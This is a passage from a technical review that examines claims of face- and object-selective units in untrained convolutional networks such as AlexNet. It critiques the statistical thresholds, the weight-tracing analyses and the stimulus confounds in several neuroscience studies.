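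The linear model predicts that the silhouette index matters. If two class centroids are a distance b apart and the images in each class scatter by a around their centroid, a random unit's average responses to the two classes typically differ by σb, and its responses within each class typically spread by about σa. The ratio of that difference to that spread is a d-prime with a typical size of b/a, and the silhouette index also rises with b/a.

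Baek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.585 between a class's silhouette index and its number of selective units, so the index accounts for about a third of the variation in that number. No class with an index below 0.036 had any selective units. The correlation's P value is consistent with a sample of about 40 classes, which suggests that the calculation included faces and the 39 ImageNet classes with selective units but left out the 961 with none.

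The cutoff of 0.036 is less strict than the word "cluster" suggests, because it only requires the centroids to be about 4% farther apart than the images are from their own centroid. By the ratio above, a typical random unit would have a d-prime of about 1 between two such classes. That is more than enough for a unit to prefer a class to one other, but it may not be enough for the unit to prefer that class to 999 others.

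The index also doesn't capture how the classes are arranged. In the two-pixel example, some units prefer chairs but none prefer hands, because hands lie between the other classes. The two classes are almost equally distinct by average distance, since the average hand is at a distance of about 12 from the other averages and the average chair about 13. The distance from a class to the hull of the others, which Damle and Sun use, might predict the number of selective units better.

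Cheon and colleagues repeated the analysis with their nine classes of rendered objects, in which toilets, sofas and monitors had by far the most selective units. The counts for these three classes had standard deviations of only 54 to 68 units between networks, so the pattern was fairly stable even though every network had new weights. We would expect this if the pattern depends mainly on the images. Some of the other six classes may have few selective units because they look alike, as desks and tables do.

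The three classes with many units had higher silhouette indices than the other six, and the correlation between the index and the number of units was 0.62. Cheon and colleagues report a P value below 10⁻²⁰ for this correlation, which is only possible if they counted each class in each network as a separate observation. But all the networks were tested on the same nine classes, and a correlation of 0.62 across nine independent points would have a P value of about 0.075. The result agrees with that of Baek and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence than the reported P value implies.

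### Preferences across viewpoints

Cheon and colleagues tested whether units keep their preference for a class when its objects are seen from different angles, since a preference limited to front views would be of little use for detecting them. They turned each of their three-dimensional models in steps of 15 degrees from one side view to the other and recorded where the response to the target class stopped being significantly stronger than the response to other objects. The toilet units kept their preference over a range of about 105 degrees.

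A toilet turned by 15 degrees looks much the same, so some tolerance to rotation is inevitable. As a baseline, Cheon and colleagues correlated the pixels of the front view with those of each rotated view. For toilets, sofas and monitors, the units' preferences lasted over a significantly wider range of angles than the pixel correlation did. They concluded that similarity between the images doesn't fully explain the tolerance.

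Pixel correlation is a weak baseline because it can drop sharply when edges move by a few pixels, whereas pooling makes all units, selective or not, less sensitive to such shifts. Correlating blurred images would be fairer. The screening process also favored units with some tolerance to viewpoint, because its images showed objects turned by random angles of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A unit that responded only to toilets seen from straight ahead would have been unlikely to be selected.

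Cheon and colleagues then divided the selective units into two types. Viewpoint-specific units respond most strongly at one of five angles, while viewpoint-invariant units show no significant difference in response between the angles. For toilets, they found an average of 765 specific and 130 invariant units in Conv4, and 504 specific and 96 invariant units in Conv5. Like Baek and colleagues, they report that invariance increases with depth, though the share of invariant toilet units rises only slightly, from 0.20% of all units in Conv4 to 0.22% in Conv5.

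Such counts depend heavily on the criterion. Some face cells in monkeys respond equally to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to the front view, and Baek and colleagues reported units with this mirror-symmetric pattern in random networks. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues reproduced the finding in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024), but noticed that many units with lopsided patterns also met the criterion. Under a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer of a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as the same layer of untrained networks.

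Farzmahdi and colleagues also measured how similarly an untrained AlexNet responds to an image and to its mirror image. They found some similarity for photographs and rendered objects but none for random noise. This similarity therefore depends on structure in the images, just as the preferences for particular classes do.

### Tracing the weights from Conv4 to Conv5

According to Cheon and colleagues, a viewpoint-invariant unit responds to toilets from any angle because it combines input from units in the previous layer that each respond to toilets from one angle. To check this, they traced the weights between Conv4 and Conv5 in 20 random networks. On average, toilet-selective units in Conv5 had higher weights on toilet-selective units in Conv4 than on other Conv4 units. Viewpoint-specific units had their highest weights on Conv4 units that preferred the same angle. In viewpoint-invariant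 units, the weights didn't differ significantly between Conv4 units with different preferred angles (P = 0.313).

The researchers also generated a preferred feature image for each type of unit, a synthetic image of the pattern that activates it most strongly. They could closely reproduce the image for invariant units by adding the images for specific units in roughly equal proportions.

These results describe correctly how the selected units come to have their preferences. But selecting units for a preference is enough to produce this pattern of weights. Let d be the difference between the average Conv4 response pattern for toilets and that for other objects, so that a Conv5 unit's gap, before the rectifier, is g = w·d. Across all units, the average weight on any input is zero. Across only those units with a particular gap g, it is:

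average weight on input i = g × dᵢ / ‖d‖²

For units that prefer toilets, the gap g is positive. Their average weight is positive on every input that responds more to toilets than to other objects, and negative on every input that responds less. If all 1,728 inputs differ equally between toilets and other objects, a unit whose gap is three standard deviations above zero has weights shifted by an average of only about 7% of a weight's standard deviation. This shift is too small to see in a single weight, but it is obvious in the average over hundreds of units in 20 networks.

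If someone rolls ten dice thousands of times and keeps only the rolls with the highest totals, those rolls will contain many sixes. The sixes explain the totals, but they don't show that the dice are loaded. The same reasoning applies to viewpoint. Units selected for responding to one angle will tend to have higher weights on inputs that favour that angle, and units selected for responding equally to all angles will tend to have weights that balance out.

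The weights in a random network are independent, so the weight between a Conv4 unit and a Conv5 unit can't depend on what the Conv4 unit responds to. The wiring analysis is therefore not evidence that the network is organized to detect toilets or anything else.

It also does not establish how much the toilet units in Conv5 depend on those in Conv4. The 895 toilet units in Conv4 make up 1.4% of the layer, so a typical Conv5 unit has about 24 of them among its 1,728 inputs. Its preference may come mostly from the other 1,700 or so, each of which responds slightly differently to toilets and other objects. Setting the weights from the 24 to zero would show whether the preference survives without them.

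The formula also predicts what should happen to a selected unit on a new set of images. If d′ is the difference between the class averages in the new set, the average gap becomes:

average gap on new images = g × (d·d′) / ‖d‖²

The preference carries over in full if d′ is the same as d, and disappears on average if the two are at right angles. Faces in different sets tend to have a similar layout, but their pose can change, and the objects used for comparison can change completely. We should therefore expect random units to keep their preference on some new images but not on others. Two later studies found such failures. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, report that units selected in untrained networks with a lenient threshold did not consistently keep their preference on new images. Janini and Cichy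 (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, report that candidate face units in an untrained network lost theirs.

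## Statistical thresholds and the number of units found

A preference that disappears on new images may never have existed. Chance explains almost none of the 250 face-selective units in Conv5, although Baek and colleagues ran over 200,000 statistical tests on each network, enough that we would expect some units to pass by chance. The bigger problem is that a unit can pass with a real but small preference.

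### How many units would pass by luck

The selection rule required P < 0.001 in a two-sided test for each comparison. If a unit's responses had nothing to do with the class of the image, one comparison would reach that threshold one time in a thousand, and half of those times the difference would favour the other class. The chance of passing in the right direction is therefore 0.0005. For all the units in Conv5, that gives:

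43,264 × 0.0005 ≈ 22 units

This is the number for a single comparison, such as faces against hands, but a face-selective unit has to pass all five. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same 200 responses to faces, and a unit that happens to respond strongly to those faces is more likely to pass each one. Even so, the chance of passing all five is only about 3 in 10 million, or one false positive in about every 70 networks. If scrambled faces were not a comparison class, a unit would have to pass only four comparisons, and there would be one false positive in about every 27 networks.

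Baek and colleagues found 250 units per network, thousands of times more than the expected number of false positives, so multiple testing alone cannot explain the result. Similarity between units in a network doesn't change this conclusion, because it makes the number of false positives vary more between networks without changing the average.

### How small a preference can pass

A low P value is evidence against the hypothesis that a unit responds to two classes in exactly the same way. In a random network that hypothesis is almost always false, because a random unit has some preference between any two classes whose average images differ. The number of units found therefore depends on how large a preference must be to pass the threshold.

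The rank-sum test is equivalent to comparing every face with every image of the other class, which makes 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs, and counting how often the face gets the stronger response. With no difference between the classes, the expected share is 0.5. With n images per class, the standard deviation of that share is:

√((2n + 1) / 12n²)

With 200 images per class, the fraction of face/non-face pairs in which a unit responds more strongly to the face has a standard deviation of 0.0289 under the null hypothesis. A two-sided P value of 0.001 corresponds to 3.29 standard deviations, so a unit passes if it responds more strongly to the face in at least about 59.5% of pairs. If the responses to each class are normally distributed with equal variance, this threshold corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.34.

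A unit at this pass mark would be a very poor face detector. Its response would exceed even the best cut-off for 57% of faces and 43% of hands. Gale and colleagues recommend judging units by maximum informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best cut-off. This unit would score about 0.14, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

The pass mark also depends on the number of images:

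| Images per class | Share of pairs the face must win | Smallest d-prime that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 1.21 |
| 50 | 69% | 0.70 |
| 200 | 59.5% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 51% | 0.05 |

With enough images, every unit that responds even slightly more to faces than to each of the other classes would pass the statistical threshold. If equal numbers of units responded most strongly to each of the six classes, about 7,200 units in Conv5 would pass. The count of 250 therefore depends on the number of images as well as on the network.

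Correcting for multiple tests would raise the d-prime a unit needs to pass, but that value would still depend on the number of images. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by the 216,320 comparisons in Conv5 gives a threshold of about 0.0000002. With 200 images per class, a unit would need a d-prime of 0.54 to pass. With about 500 images per class, the required d-prime would fall back to 0.34.

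If the six classes were all equally far apart in the network's responses, a random unit's d-prime between two classes would typically need to be only about a quarter for 0.58% of units, or 250, to pass as face-selective. This is only a rough guide, because real classes are not equally far apart, as the 772 horn units and 7 hand units show. But differences as small as a d-prime of a quarter are hard to remove from a set of photographs. Even after matching for luminance and contrast, faces and flowers still differ in where their light and dark parts lie.

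### When more images give fewer units

In a similar dispute about units that respond to numbers of dots, using more test images reduced the number of units found. Other researchers had reported that 9.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer of a trained object-recognition network were selective for number. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the test on the same kind of network with random weights and found 12.8%. The original test used seven images for each of 48 combinations of number and drawing style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images per combination, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

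The rule for selecting units required an effect of number with P < 0.01. A unit whose responses are unrelated to the images meets this requirement about 1% of the time, however many images or units there are, so chance can't account for the 12.8% of units selected. Zhang and Wu attributed the original finding to too few images for a layer of 37,632 units, but a small sample does not by itself produce this many false positives.

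A likelier explanation is the other half of the rule, which required a unit to show no significant effect of drawing style and no significant interaction between style and number. A test with few images can miss such effects, while more images make them detectable and so disqualify the unit. If so, the units did respond differently to different numbers of dots, but their responses also depended on how the dots were drawn. This still supports Zhang and Wu's view that the units had no abstract sense of number. Using more images doesn't always eliminate every selective unit. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, 68.4% of units were selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination.

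The face screen requires only differences between classes, so adding more images of the same sort should increase the number of units that pass.

### Units are not independent samples

Units in the same network are not independent, although it is reasonable to count those with the same filter separately. Two neighbouring units in a Conv5 channel have the same weights, and the image patches they cover overlap by about 90%. Units in different channels have different weights but often take input from the same Conv4 responses. All the units in a network depend on the same random filters in the earlier layers.

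The variation between networks gives an idea of how strongly the units are related. If each unit in Conv5 had an independent 0.58% chance of being face-selective, the number per network would have a standard deviation of about 16. The actual standard deviation was 63, so the variance was about 16 times as large, as it would be if units came in independent groups of 16 that were either all face-selective or all not.

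A P value calculated by treating every unit as a separate observation can be far too low. Baek and colleagues compared the selectivity of 4,267 units from untrained networks with that of 2,452 units from trained ones, and reported a P value of about 10⁻²⁸. If the units came from ten networks of each kind, a rank-sum test on the networks' averages could not give a P value below about 10⁻⁵, even if every average in one group was higher than every average in the other. When Baek and colleagues compared the number of face-selective units, they used the network as the sample, which is the better choice. It also makes their main count quite precise. With 100 networks, the average of 250 face-selective units per network has a standard error of about 6.

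Treating units as independent can also make a random network look less like a brain than it is. The test that found a difference between the scores of random units and monkey neurons made this assumption, so the evidence for that difference is weaker than the P value indicates.

Averaging responses over a group of units raises a related problem, because many weak preferences can add up to a strong one. If k units have the same d-prime and the same spread, and their responses within a class have a correlation of ρ, the d-prime of their average response is:

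group d-prime = d-prime × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If 250 units each have a d-prime at the threshold of 0.34, and the correlation between units is 0.1, the group's d-prime is about 1.06. The group then responds more strongly to the face in 77% of pairs, although each unit does so in only 59.5%. The individual units may therefore have only slight preferences even when Baek and colleagues report a clear group response to intact or new faces.

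### Four measures of the same units

The choice of measure can affect the number of face-selective units as much as the choice of threshold. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four criteria to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. Their main network had learned both to recognize individual faces and to categorize objects. They showed it images from the localizer that Baek and colleagues had adapted, and counted a unit as face-selective if it met one of these criteria:

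- a face-selectivity index above 0.3, which they describe as a response to faces at least twice as strong as the response to other images
- a d-prime above 0.65
- a rank-sum test showing a preference for faces over all other classes, with P < 0.001
- t-tests showing a preference for faces over each other class, with P < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests

The name of Lado and Dobs's first criterion, "face-selectivity index", is confusing because they use it for a ratio of responses, while Baek and colleagues use it for a d-prime. Lado and Dobs's second criterion is the one that resembles Baek and colleagues' index, and their third resembles the selection rule Baek and colleagues used.

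In the trained network, the ratio criterion selected up to 20% of the units in a layer, while none of the other three selected more than 3%. Two hypothetical units show how the criteria can disagree. The first responds to only 8 of 200 faces and 4 of 200 images in each other class, always with the same strength. Its average response to faces is twice its average response to any other class, so it passes the ratio criterion, but its d-prime is only 0.12 and a rank-sum test finds no significant difference. The second responds strongly to all images, with an average of 10.7 for faces and 10 for each other class, and a standard deviation of 1. Its d-prime of 0.7 passes the second criterion, and with 200 images per class it would easily pass both significance tests. But its average response to faces is only 7% stronger than to other classes, so it fails the ratio criterion.

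Gale and colleagues had already found that an index with the same difference-over-sum form gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity in trained AlexNet. The first imaginary unit scores 0.33 on that index but misses 96% of the faces.

Lado and Dobs also scored whole channels by combining the responses of all their units. This changed the order of the criteria, and d-prime became the most lenient, selecting up to 35% of channels. Averaging the responses gave fewer selective channels than taking their maximum or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared responses). Only the ratio criterion showed a clear increase in selectivity with depth, which Baek and colleagues treat as one of the similarities to the monkey brain.

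Lado and Dobs tested which channels the trained network relies on by lesioning, which means switching off parts of a network and measuring how much its performance drops. They compared the lesion ranking of channels in the last convolutional layer with the ranking from each of four selectivity measures. The ratio came closest, with a correlation of −0.29, which is presumably negative because rank 1 went to the most important channel. This correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank, so even the best measure is a poor predictor of how much a channel contributes.

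Lado and Dobs also used each of the four criteria to select 96 channels, then trained a classifier to identify 100 people from the channels' responses. Accuracy was very similar for all four criteria. But they don't report how well 96 other channels would have done, so identity information may simply be widespread in the layer.

All of these results come from the trained network, so they do not show how many units each criterion would select in an untrained one. Lado and Dobs made only one comparison with random weights, using the saved initial weights of a second network trained on the same tasks. They ranked the units by each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed. From the seventh convolutional layer on, the measures agreed less in the untrained network than in the trained one, and agreement increased with depth only after training.

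We would expect this if preferences in the untrained network are small. A unit with a very strong preference for faces scores highly on any sensible measure. The ranking of units with slight preferences depends more on other properties, such as overall response strength, which the measures treat differently.

### Stricter thresholds

Selective units remain in untrained networks after correction for multiple tests. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, searched AlexNet for units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. Their correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected units to 5%. In the first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units in an untrained network still passed, compared with 35.7% in a trained one. Such a correction removes units that pass by chance, but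 it isn't meant to remove units with small, real preferences.

The untrained and trained layers differed more in the strength of their units' preferences than in the number of selective units. The t value, which is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, averaged 6.6 for the selective units in the untrained layer and 13.4 for those in the trained one. Prince and colleagues also tried a twofold-response rule, stricter than the t-test in some layers and more lenient in others. In the trained network, the two rules selected units with very similar average responses to new images. The choice of rule may therefore affect which units are selected more than it affects the group's average behaviour.

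Dipani and Ratan Murty set a much stricter threshold, requiring a t value above 7 for faces against every other category (a P value of about 10⁻¹¹). None of their 20 untrained networks, five each of four architectures, met their criterion for category selectivity. They found some units when they lowered the threshold to 3.

These thresholds are easier to compare as d-primes. For two classes with n images each, the t value is d-prime × √(n/2). The P values Dipani and Ratan Murty give for their thresholds imply about 288 images per category, if the categories were equal in size. Janini and Cichy used 150 images per category to select their candidate units.

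| Study | Threshold for each comparison | Smallest d-prime that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, lenient | t > 3 | 0.25 |
| Baek and colleagues | rank-sum test, P < 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Janini and Cichy, first step | t-test, P < 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, strict | t > 7 | 0.58 |
| Lado and Dobs, second criterion | d-prime > 0.65 | 0.65 |

Tightening the P value threshold from 0.001 to 10⁻¹¹ less than doubles the preference for faces that a unit must show, but in a random network this removes nearly all the face-selective units. In the simplified model with six equally distant classes, the required preference rises from 0.34 to 0.58, and the number of face-selective units in Conv5 falls from 250 to about 6. Whether untrained networks are said to have such units can therefore depend on a fairly modest change in the definition.

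The results are still not fully consistent. The untrained units that Prince and colleagues found had an average t value of 6.6, so many of them presumably exceeded 7, but Dipani and Ratan Murty found no untrained network that met their criterion. The two groups may have examined different layers or combined their comparisons differently.

### Yes-or-no labels and single networks

Reviewers for the journal eLife raised similar objections in their published reports on a preprint, *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. The preprint described an AlexNet trained after all pictures of faces had been removed from its training set. It reported that 2 of the 256 channels in Conv5 were face-selective, compared with 4 in an ordinary trained AlexNet.

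One reviewer noted that each number came from a single network. Another round of training might have produced four channels in both networks, or none in one and two in the other. The reviewer recommended training several networks of each kind and running the statistics across them as if they were individual subjects. The reviewer also objected to dividing channels into selective and non-selective, since neuroscientists usually treat selectivity as a matter of degree. A count above a cut-off can't show how the whole distribution of preferences has shifted. Kanwisher, the other reviewer, thought the paper overstated its claim that face-selective channels had emerged, because there were only two and the one shown was weakly selective.

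In the published version, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) partly answered these objections. They trained five more networks on images without faces and found one or two face-selective channels in each. They also reported how much more strongly the channels responded to faces than to the next-best category, a ratio that averaged 1.29 without faces in training and 3.63 with them. Most of that difference was not visible in the counts of two and four channels. But they still compared several networks trained without faces with a single ordinary AlexNet.

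Baek and colleagues' study of untrained networks is much stronger on the first point because it used 100 networks for its main count, but it is more exposed to the second objection. They report an index of preference strength, but only for units that already passed the test. Their comparison with shuffled responses again shows only that the preference is greater than zero, which is a very low standard for a random network.

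### The case for a lenient screen

A low threshold is reasonable for a first screen that only selects candidates for further tests, since a strict one can miss units with modest but reliable preferences. Janini and Cichy used a first screen about as lenient as Baek and colleagues' rule, and it required a stronger response to faces than to just two other categories. They then tested the candidates on two other sets of images. In the final stage of all eight of their trained networks, the candidates kept their preference as a group, whereas those from the untrained network did not. The screen was lenient for both kinds of network, so its leniency alone can't explain the difference.

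The second step must use new images because selection exaggerates preferences. With 200 images per class, the measured d-prime of a unit has a standard error of about 0.1, so a unit whose true d-prime is 0.2 has about an 8% chance of reaching 0.34 in any one comparison. Units with such weak preferences can greatly outnumber those with stronger ones, so many of the units that pass may owe part of their score to luck, though almost none owe all of it. New images of the same kinds would show how much of the measured preference was luck. Images of other kinds are needed to tell whether the rest is a preference for faces or for something the faces in one localizer share.

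## Stimulus sets and tests on new images

Portraits tend to show a centered, upright oval with hair at the top, two dark eye regions in the upper half and a mouth below them. Photographs of chairs vary more, because chairs come in more shapes and people photograph them from more angles. A randomly initialized unit can respond to the layout that portraits share without detecting faces in any useful sense, so its apparent preference for faces depends on the image set as much as on the network.

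### How an image set favours faces

In the linear model, a random unit's preference between two classes grows with the distance between their average images. Suppose we give every image the same average brightness and contrast. If two images from one class have an average pixel-by-pixel correlation of r, the average of many such images has √r times the contrast of a single image. With invented correlations of 0.1 for faces and 0.01 for chairs, the average face would have 32% of the contrast of a single image and still look like a blurred face, while the average chair would have 10% and be nearly plain grey.

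Classes can also differ in spatial frequency, or how finely light and dark alternate across an image. A cheek changes gradually from light to dark, while the legs and slats of a chair produce many sharp edges. In their discussion, Baek and colleagues cite earlier work on how convolution and pooling can make even a random network selective for spatial frequency.

The background also matters, because the amount visible in the middle of the frame depends on the object, even when every picture has the same kind of background. A chair, for example, has gaps that let the background show through, while a face is solid.

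### What matching removes

Baek and colleagues matched their classes in luminance, contrast, size and position, but none of these properties captures where the light and dark parts of an image lie. For example, if a picture of a face has an average brightness of mid-grey, its photographic negative has the same luminance, contrast, size, position and spatial frequencies. Yet if we measure brightness from mid-grey, a linear unit without a bias gives the two pictures exactly opposite responses.

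The check on image similarity is more informative, because similarity determines how far apart the average images are. For images scaled to a length of 1:

‖μ_face − μ_chair‖² = r_face + r_chair − 2r_between

Here r_face is the average correlation between two different faces, r_chair is the average correlation between two different chairs, and r_between is the average correlation between a face and a chair. If all three were equal, the average face and average chair images would be identical, and no linear unit applied to the pixels would respond more strongly on average to either class.

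The similarity within and between classes would have to match very closely, though. If images correlate by 0.03 more within classes than between them, a random linear unit typically has a d-prime of about √0.06, or 0.24. That is roughly the typical preference that could account for 250 face-selective units in the simplified model with six equally distant classes. Baek and colleagues describe the two similarities as statistically comparable, so we can't tell whether a difference this small remained.

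Even a perfect pixel match between faces and objects wouldn't rule out low-level image differences as the cause of face selectivity, because pooling can give a Conv5 unit similar input from two faces whose pixels barely correlate. A Conv5 unit's receptive field also covers only about half of the image's area, so two pictures with equal overall brightness can differ in brightness within that half, for example if one has a cheek in the middle and the other has the gap under a chair.

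In their follow-up on furniture and household objects, Cheon and colleagues controlled brightness more tightly. They adjusted the pixel values of objects and backgrounds to the same bell-shaped distribution, with a mean of 127.5 (the middle of the 0–255 scale) and a standard deviation of 51, so an object was no brighter or darker overall than its background. They still found hundreds of toilet-selective units per network, so a bright shape on a darker background can't fully explain the selectivity. The pattern of light and dark inside the object remained, as did its outline wherever its texture differed from the background.

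### Head angle and mirror-symmetric units

The dispute over mirror-symmetric units, which respond similarly to both profiles of a face but differently to the front view, shows how hard it is to remove low-level image differences by matching. The two profiles are roughly mirror images, so they have nearly the same area, brightness, contrast and mix of spatial frequencies. The front view can differ in all of these. A unit that responds only to the amount of bright skin in view could therefore respond similarly to both profiles and differently to the front view without representing head angle.

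Farzmahdi and colleagues had confirmed that such units occur in random networks, but they told a reviewer of their paper that they believed the units were rarer than Baek and colleagues had reported. They also argued that mirror-symmetric tuning to faces across a whole layer depends strongly on training.

Farzmahdi and colleagues used 225 three-dimensional objects in nine categories, each object rendered from nine angles. For each object, they measured how differently a layer responded to every pair of views. They then calculated an index that is high if the layer distinguishes between views but not between mirror images. In trained AlexNet, the index for faces was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onward. In an untrained AlexNet, the index stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

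Unlike faces, cars and boats had a high index from the first convolutional layer, and Farzmahdi and colleagues found that this early effect did not depend on training. A car looks roughly similar from the front and the back, so its side view is nearly symmetric and changes little when the car faces the other way. The researchers suggest that low-level features may drive the effect. The untrained network therefore has a property that neuroscientists look for in face cells, and this property appears to come from the shape of the objects.

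Farzmahdi and colleagues had equalized the average brightness and contrast of their objects across all views. They did not think low-level differences explained their main result, partly because it also held with a measure that ignores the overall strength of the responses. Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025), in *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, disagree and report that the images still contain confounds of the kind that had complicated brain-imaging studies of head rotation. They argue that even equalizing the images' spatial frequencies would not remove these confounds, because brains and trained networks both give some parts of an image more weight than others. Human vision uses far more of the cortex for the centre of gaze, and pre-trained networks tend to rely on features near the centre of the picture.

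Their report is a conference abstract and gives little detail about the size of the remaining confounds. But the argument also applies to untrained networks, since a random unit also weights some parts of its patch more heavily than others. Ramirez and colleagues propose deliberately varying low-level properties instead of trying to equalize them, then testing which model best predicts responses to images not used to fit it. For face-selective units, this could mean showing faces and objects at many brightness levels, sizes and positions, and checking whether category still predicts the response after accounting for those properties.

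### Scrambled faces and texforms

Baek and colleagues used scrambled faces and texforms to rule out simpler explanations of their units' preference for faces. The scrambled faces add little evidence, because they were among the images used to select the units, and the selection rule probably already required a stronger response to intact faces. The reported effect size implies that the intact face drew the stronger response in about 88% of pairs of one intact and one scrambled face, but the selection rule alone may explain this result.

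The texforms are a better control because they were not used to select the units. The units responded more strongly to the intact face in about 83% of face-texform pairs. The 200 intact faces were apparently also used to select the units, which may exaggerate the difference somewhat, but probably not enough to account for it. Texforms roughly preserve the spatial frequencies of the original image, so the result is good evidence that the units do not respond merely to the mix of coarse and fine detail in a face.

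A reduced response to texforms is weak evidence that the units respond to faces as such. Making a texform removes the outline of the head and the arrangement of light and dark inside it, along with everything that makes the picture recognizable as a face. A unit that responds to a bright oval above a dark patch would therefore also lose its preferred pattern.

This limit applies to scrambled controls in general. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used scrambled images to find category-selective units in trained networks, and wrote that this helps rule out selectivity driven by low- and mid-level visual features. But scrambling can only rule out features that survive it, and outlines and large smooth regions do not.

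Turning a face upside down is in some ways a stricter control, because it preserves the outline and all of the details. Baek and colleagues found a weaker response to inverted faces, so the units must have been sensitive to what was at the top and what was at the bottom, not just to the oval outline. But the imaginary unit that prefers a bright oval above a dark patch has this sensitivity too.

The tests lack a control image that keeps the layout of a face in something that is not a face. For the imaginary unit, a lampshade on a dark stand would be such a control. The image set that Janini and Cichy built for brain scans and trained networks includes photographs of objects in which people see an illusory face, each with a matched object in which they don't. If random units responded to the illusory faces as strongly as to real ones, that would suggest a preference for a rough face-like arrangement.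 If they also responded strongly to plain ovals with similar shading, even "face-like arrangement" would be too specific a description of their preference.

### New faces and old objects

Baek and colleagues tested the units on four sets of new faces. The effect sizes they report mean that, for every set, the units responded more strongly to the face in at least 73% of face/non-face pairs. But only the faces were new, so the non-face images must have come from the original localizer.

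Comparing the new faces with the old objects introduces a confound that the localizer was designed to avoid. The new faces included colour photographs and computer-generated heads, and the article does not describe matching them to the old grey objects on their cloudy backgrounds. A stronger response to the new faces could therefore be due to their colour, background or framing rather than their category. The 50 held-out faces from the localizer avoid this problem because Baek and colleagues prepared them in the same way as the objects, but this also means that they share the layout of the faces used to select the units.

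A change of background can weaken a random unit's response as easily as strengthen it, so it would be a coincidence if the change favoured faces in every set. The result is therefore some evidence that the units respond to something many pictures of faces have in common.

Baek and colleagues had suitable images for testing the units on new non-faces. In their analysis of other object classes, they showed random networks images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces from VGGFace2. They used these images to search again for selective units, and did not report whether the units selected with the localizer also preferred faces in this set. That comparison would have had its own confounds, because ImageNet photographs vary widely in framing, but it would have tested the units on many more things that might resemble a face.

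### A re-test with new images of every category

Prince and colleagues used both new faces and new non-faces. Their localizer, fLoc, has 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled images. It comes from the same source as the images that Baek and colleagues had adapted. Prince and colleagues applied it to every layer of a randomly initialized AlexNet and a trained one. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five classes, and they defined selectivity for bodies, scenes and words in the same way.

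They then showed both networks a second set of 400 colour images, 80 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. The objects in this set were more varied than those in the localizer (fLoc), which were all cars and guitars. According to Janini and Cichy, who reused the second set, its images have white backgrounds, whereas the fLoc images have phase-scrambled ones.

In the first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units were selective without training and 35.7% with training, or about 600 and 1,460 units if the layer has AlexNet's usual 4,096. The selective units had average t values of 6.6 without training and 13.4 with training. With 288 images per category, these values correspond to d-primes of about 0.55 and 1.1, which means the units respond more strongly to the preferred category in about 65% and 79% of image pairs. On the colour images, the trained units kept their preferences, but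 Prince and colleagues report that the untrained units did not.

The units' preferences were probably real but tied to the first set of images. Changing the background from cloudy grey to white alters most of the picture. Against white, almost any object is a dark shape on a bright background, so a unit that had preferred bright ovals may have had little left to respond to. The smaller size of the second set does not explain the failure. With 80 images per category, a unit that kept a d-prime of 0.55 would still have a t value of about 3.5, and averaging over hundreds of units would reveal even a much weaker preference. Selection must have exaggerated the original preferences a little, but luck cannot explain most of the preference in units with an average t of 6.6.

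Testing the units on a white background is fair if the claim is that they are face detectors, because a face detector has to work on a white background, and the trained units did. If the claim were only that random units have preferences, the test would be unfair, since an untrained network has had no opportunity to learn that backgrounds are irrelevant.

The untrained units also did worse on natural photographs. Prince and colleagues used category-selective units to predict how 11 category-selective areas of the human brain responded to 515 photographs not used for fitting. The trained units predicted an area's average response significantly better than units from an untrained network or two simple models of image statistics in 31 of 33 comparisons. The untrained units and the simple models almost entirely failed to predict which photographs produced similar patterns of activity in an area.

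Prince and colleagues did not set out to repeat the 2021 experiment exactly, and the two designs differ in several ways:

| | Baek and colleagues | Prince and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with the main result | Conv5 | First fully connected layer |
| Normalization | None mentioned | Group normalization |
| Images per class for selection | 200 | 288 (144 scrambled) |
| Classes compared with faces | Hands, horns, flowers, chairs, scrambled faces | Bodies, scenes, objects, words, scrambled images |
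| Test for each comparison | Rank-sum test, P < 0.001 | t-test, corrected to 5% false positives |
| Categories in the reported share | Faces | Faces, bodies, scenes and words together |
| New images | Faces | Faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects |

The 14.6% can't be compared with the 0.58% in Conv5 because it covers four categories, and most of the units might prefer words or scenes. The criterion behind the 14.6% was also more lenient. When a large majority of units respond differently to two classes, the correction that Prince and colleagues used leaves the threshold for each comparison close to P = 0.05. With 288 images per class, a d-prime of about 0.17 is then enough, half of what Baek and colleagues' rule required.

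Other differences could have affected whether the preferences carried over. Group normalization rescales the responses of groups of channels separately for each image, which changes how a network responds to a new background. Units in the fully connected layer take input from the whole picture, so the background can affect them more than it affects Conv5 units. Face-selective units in Conv5 of a plain random AlexNet might do better on the colour images.

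### Further tests on untrained networks

Two more recent studies make it less likely that the failure was specific to one network or one set of images. In Janini and Cichy's tests, the candidate face units that lost their preference were in an untrained ResNet-50, which is newer and much deeper than AlexNet. One of the two test sets was the colour set with white backgrounds, but the other was greyscale with phase-scrambled backgrounds, so a white background can't be the only cause.

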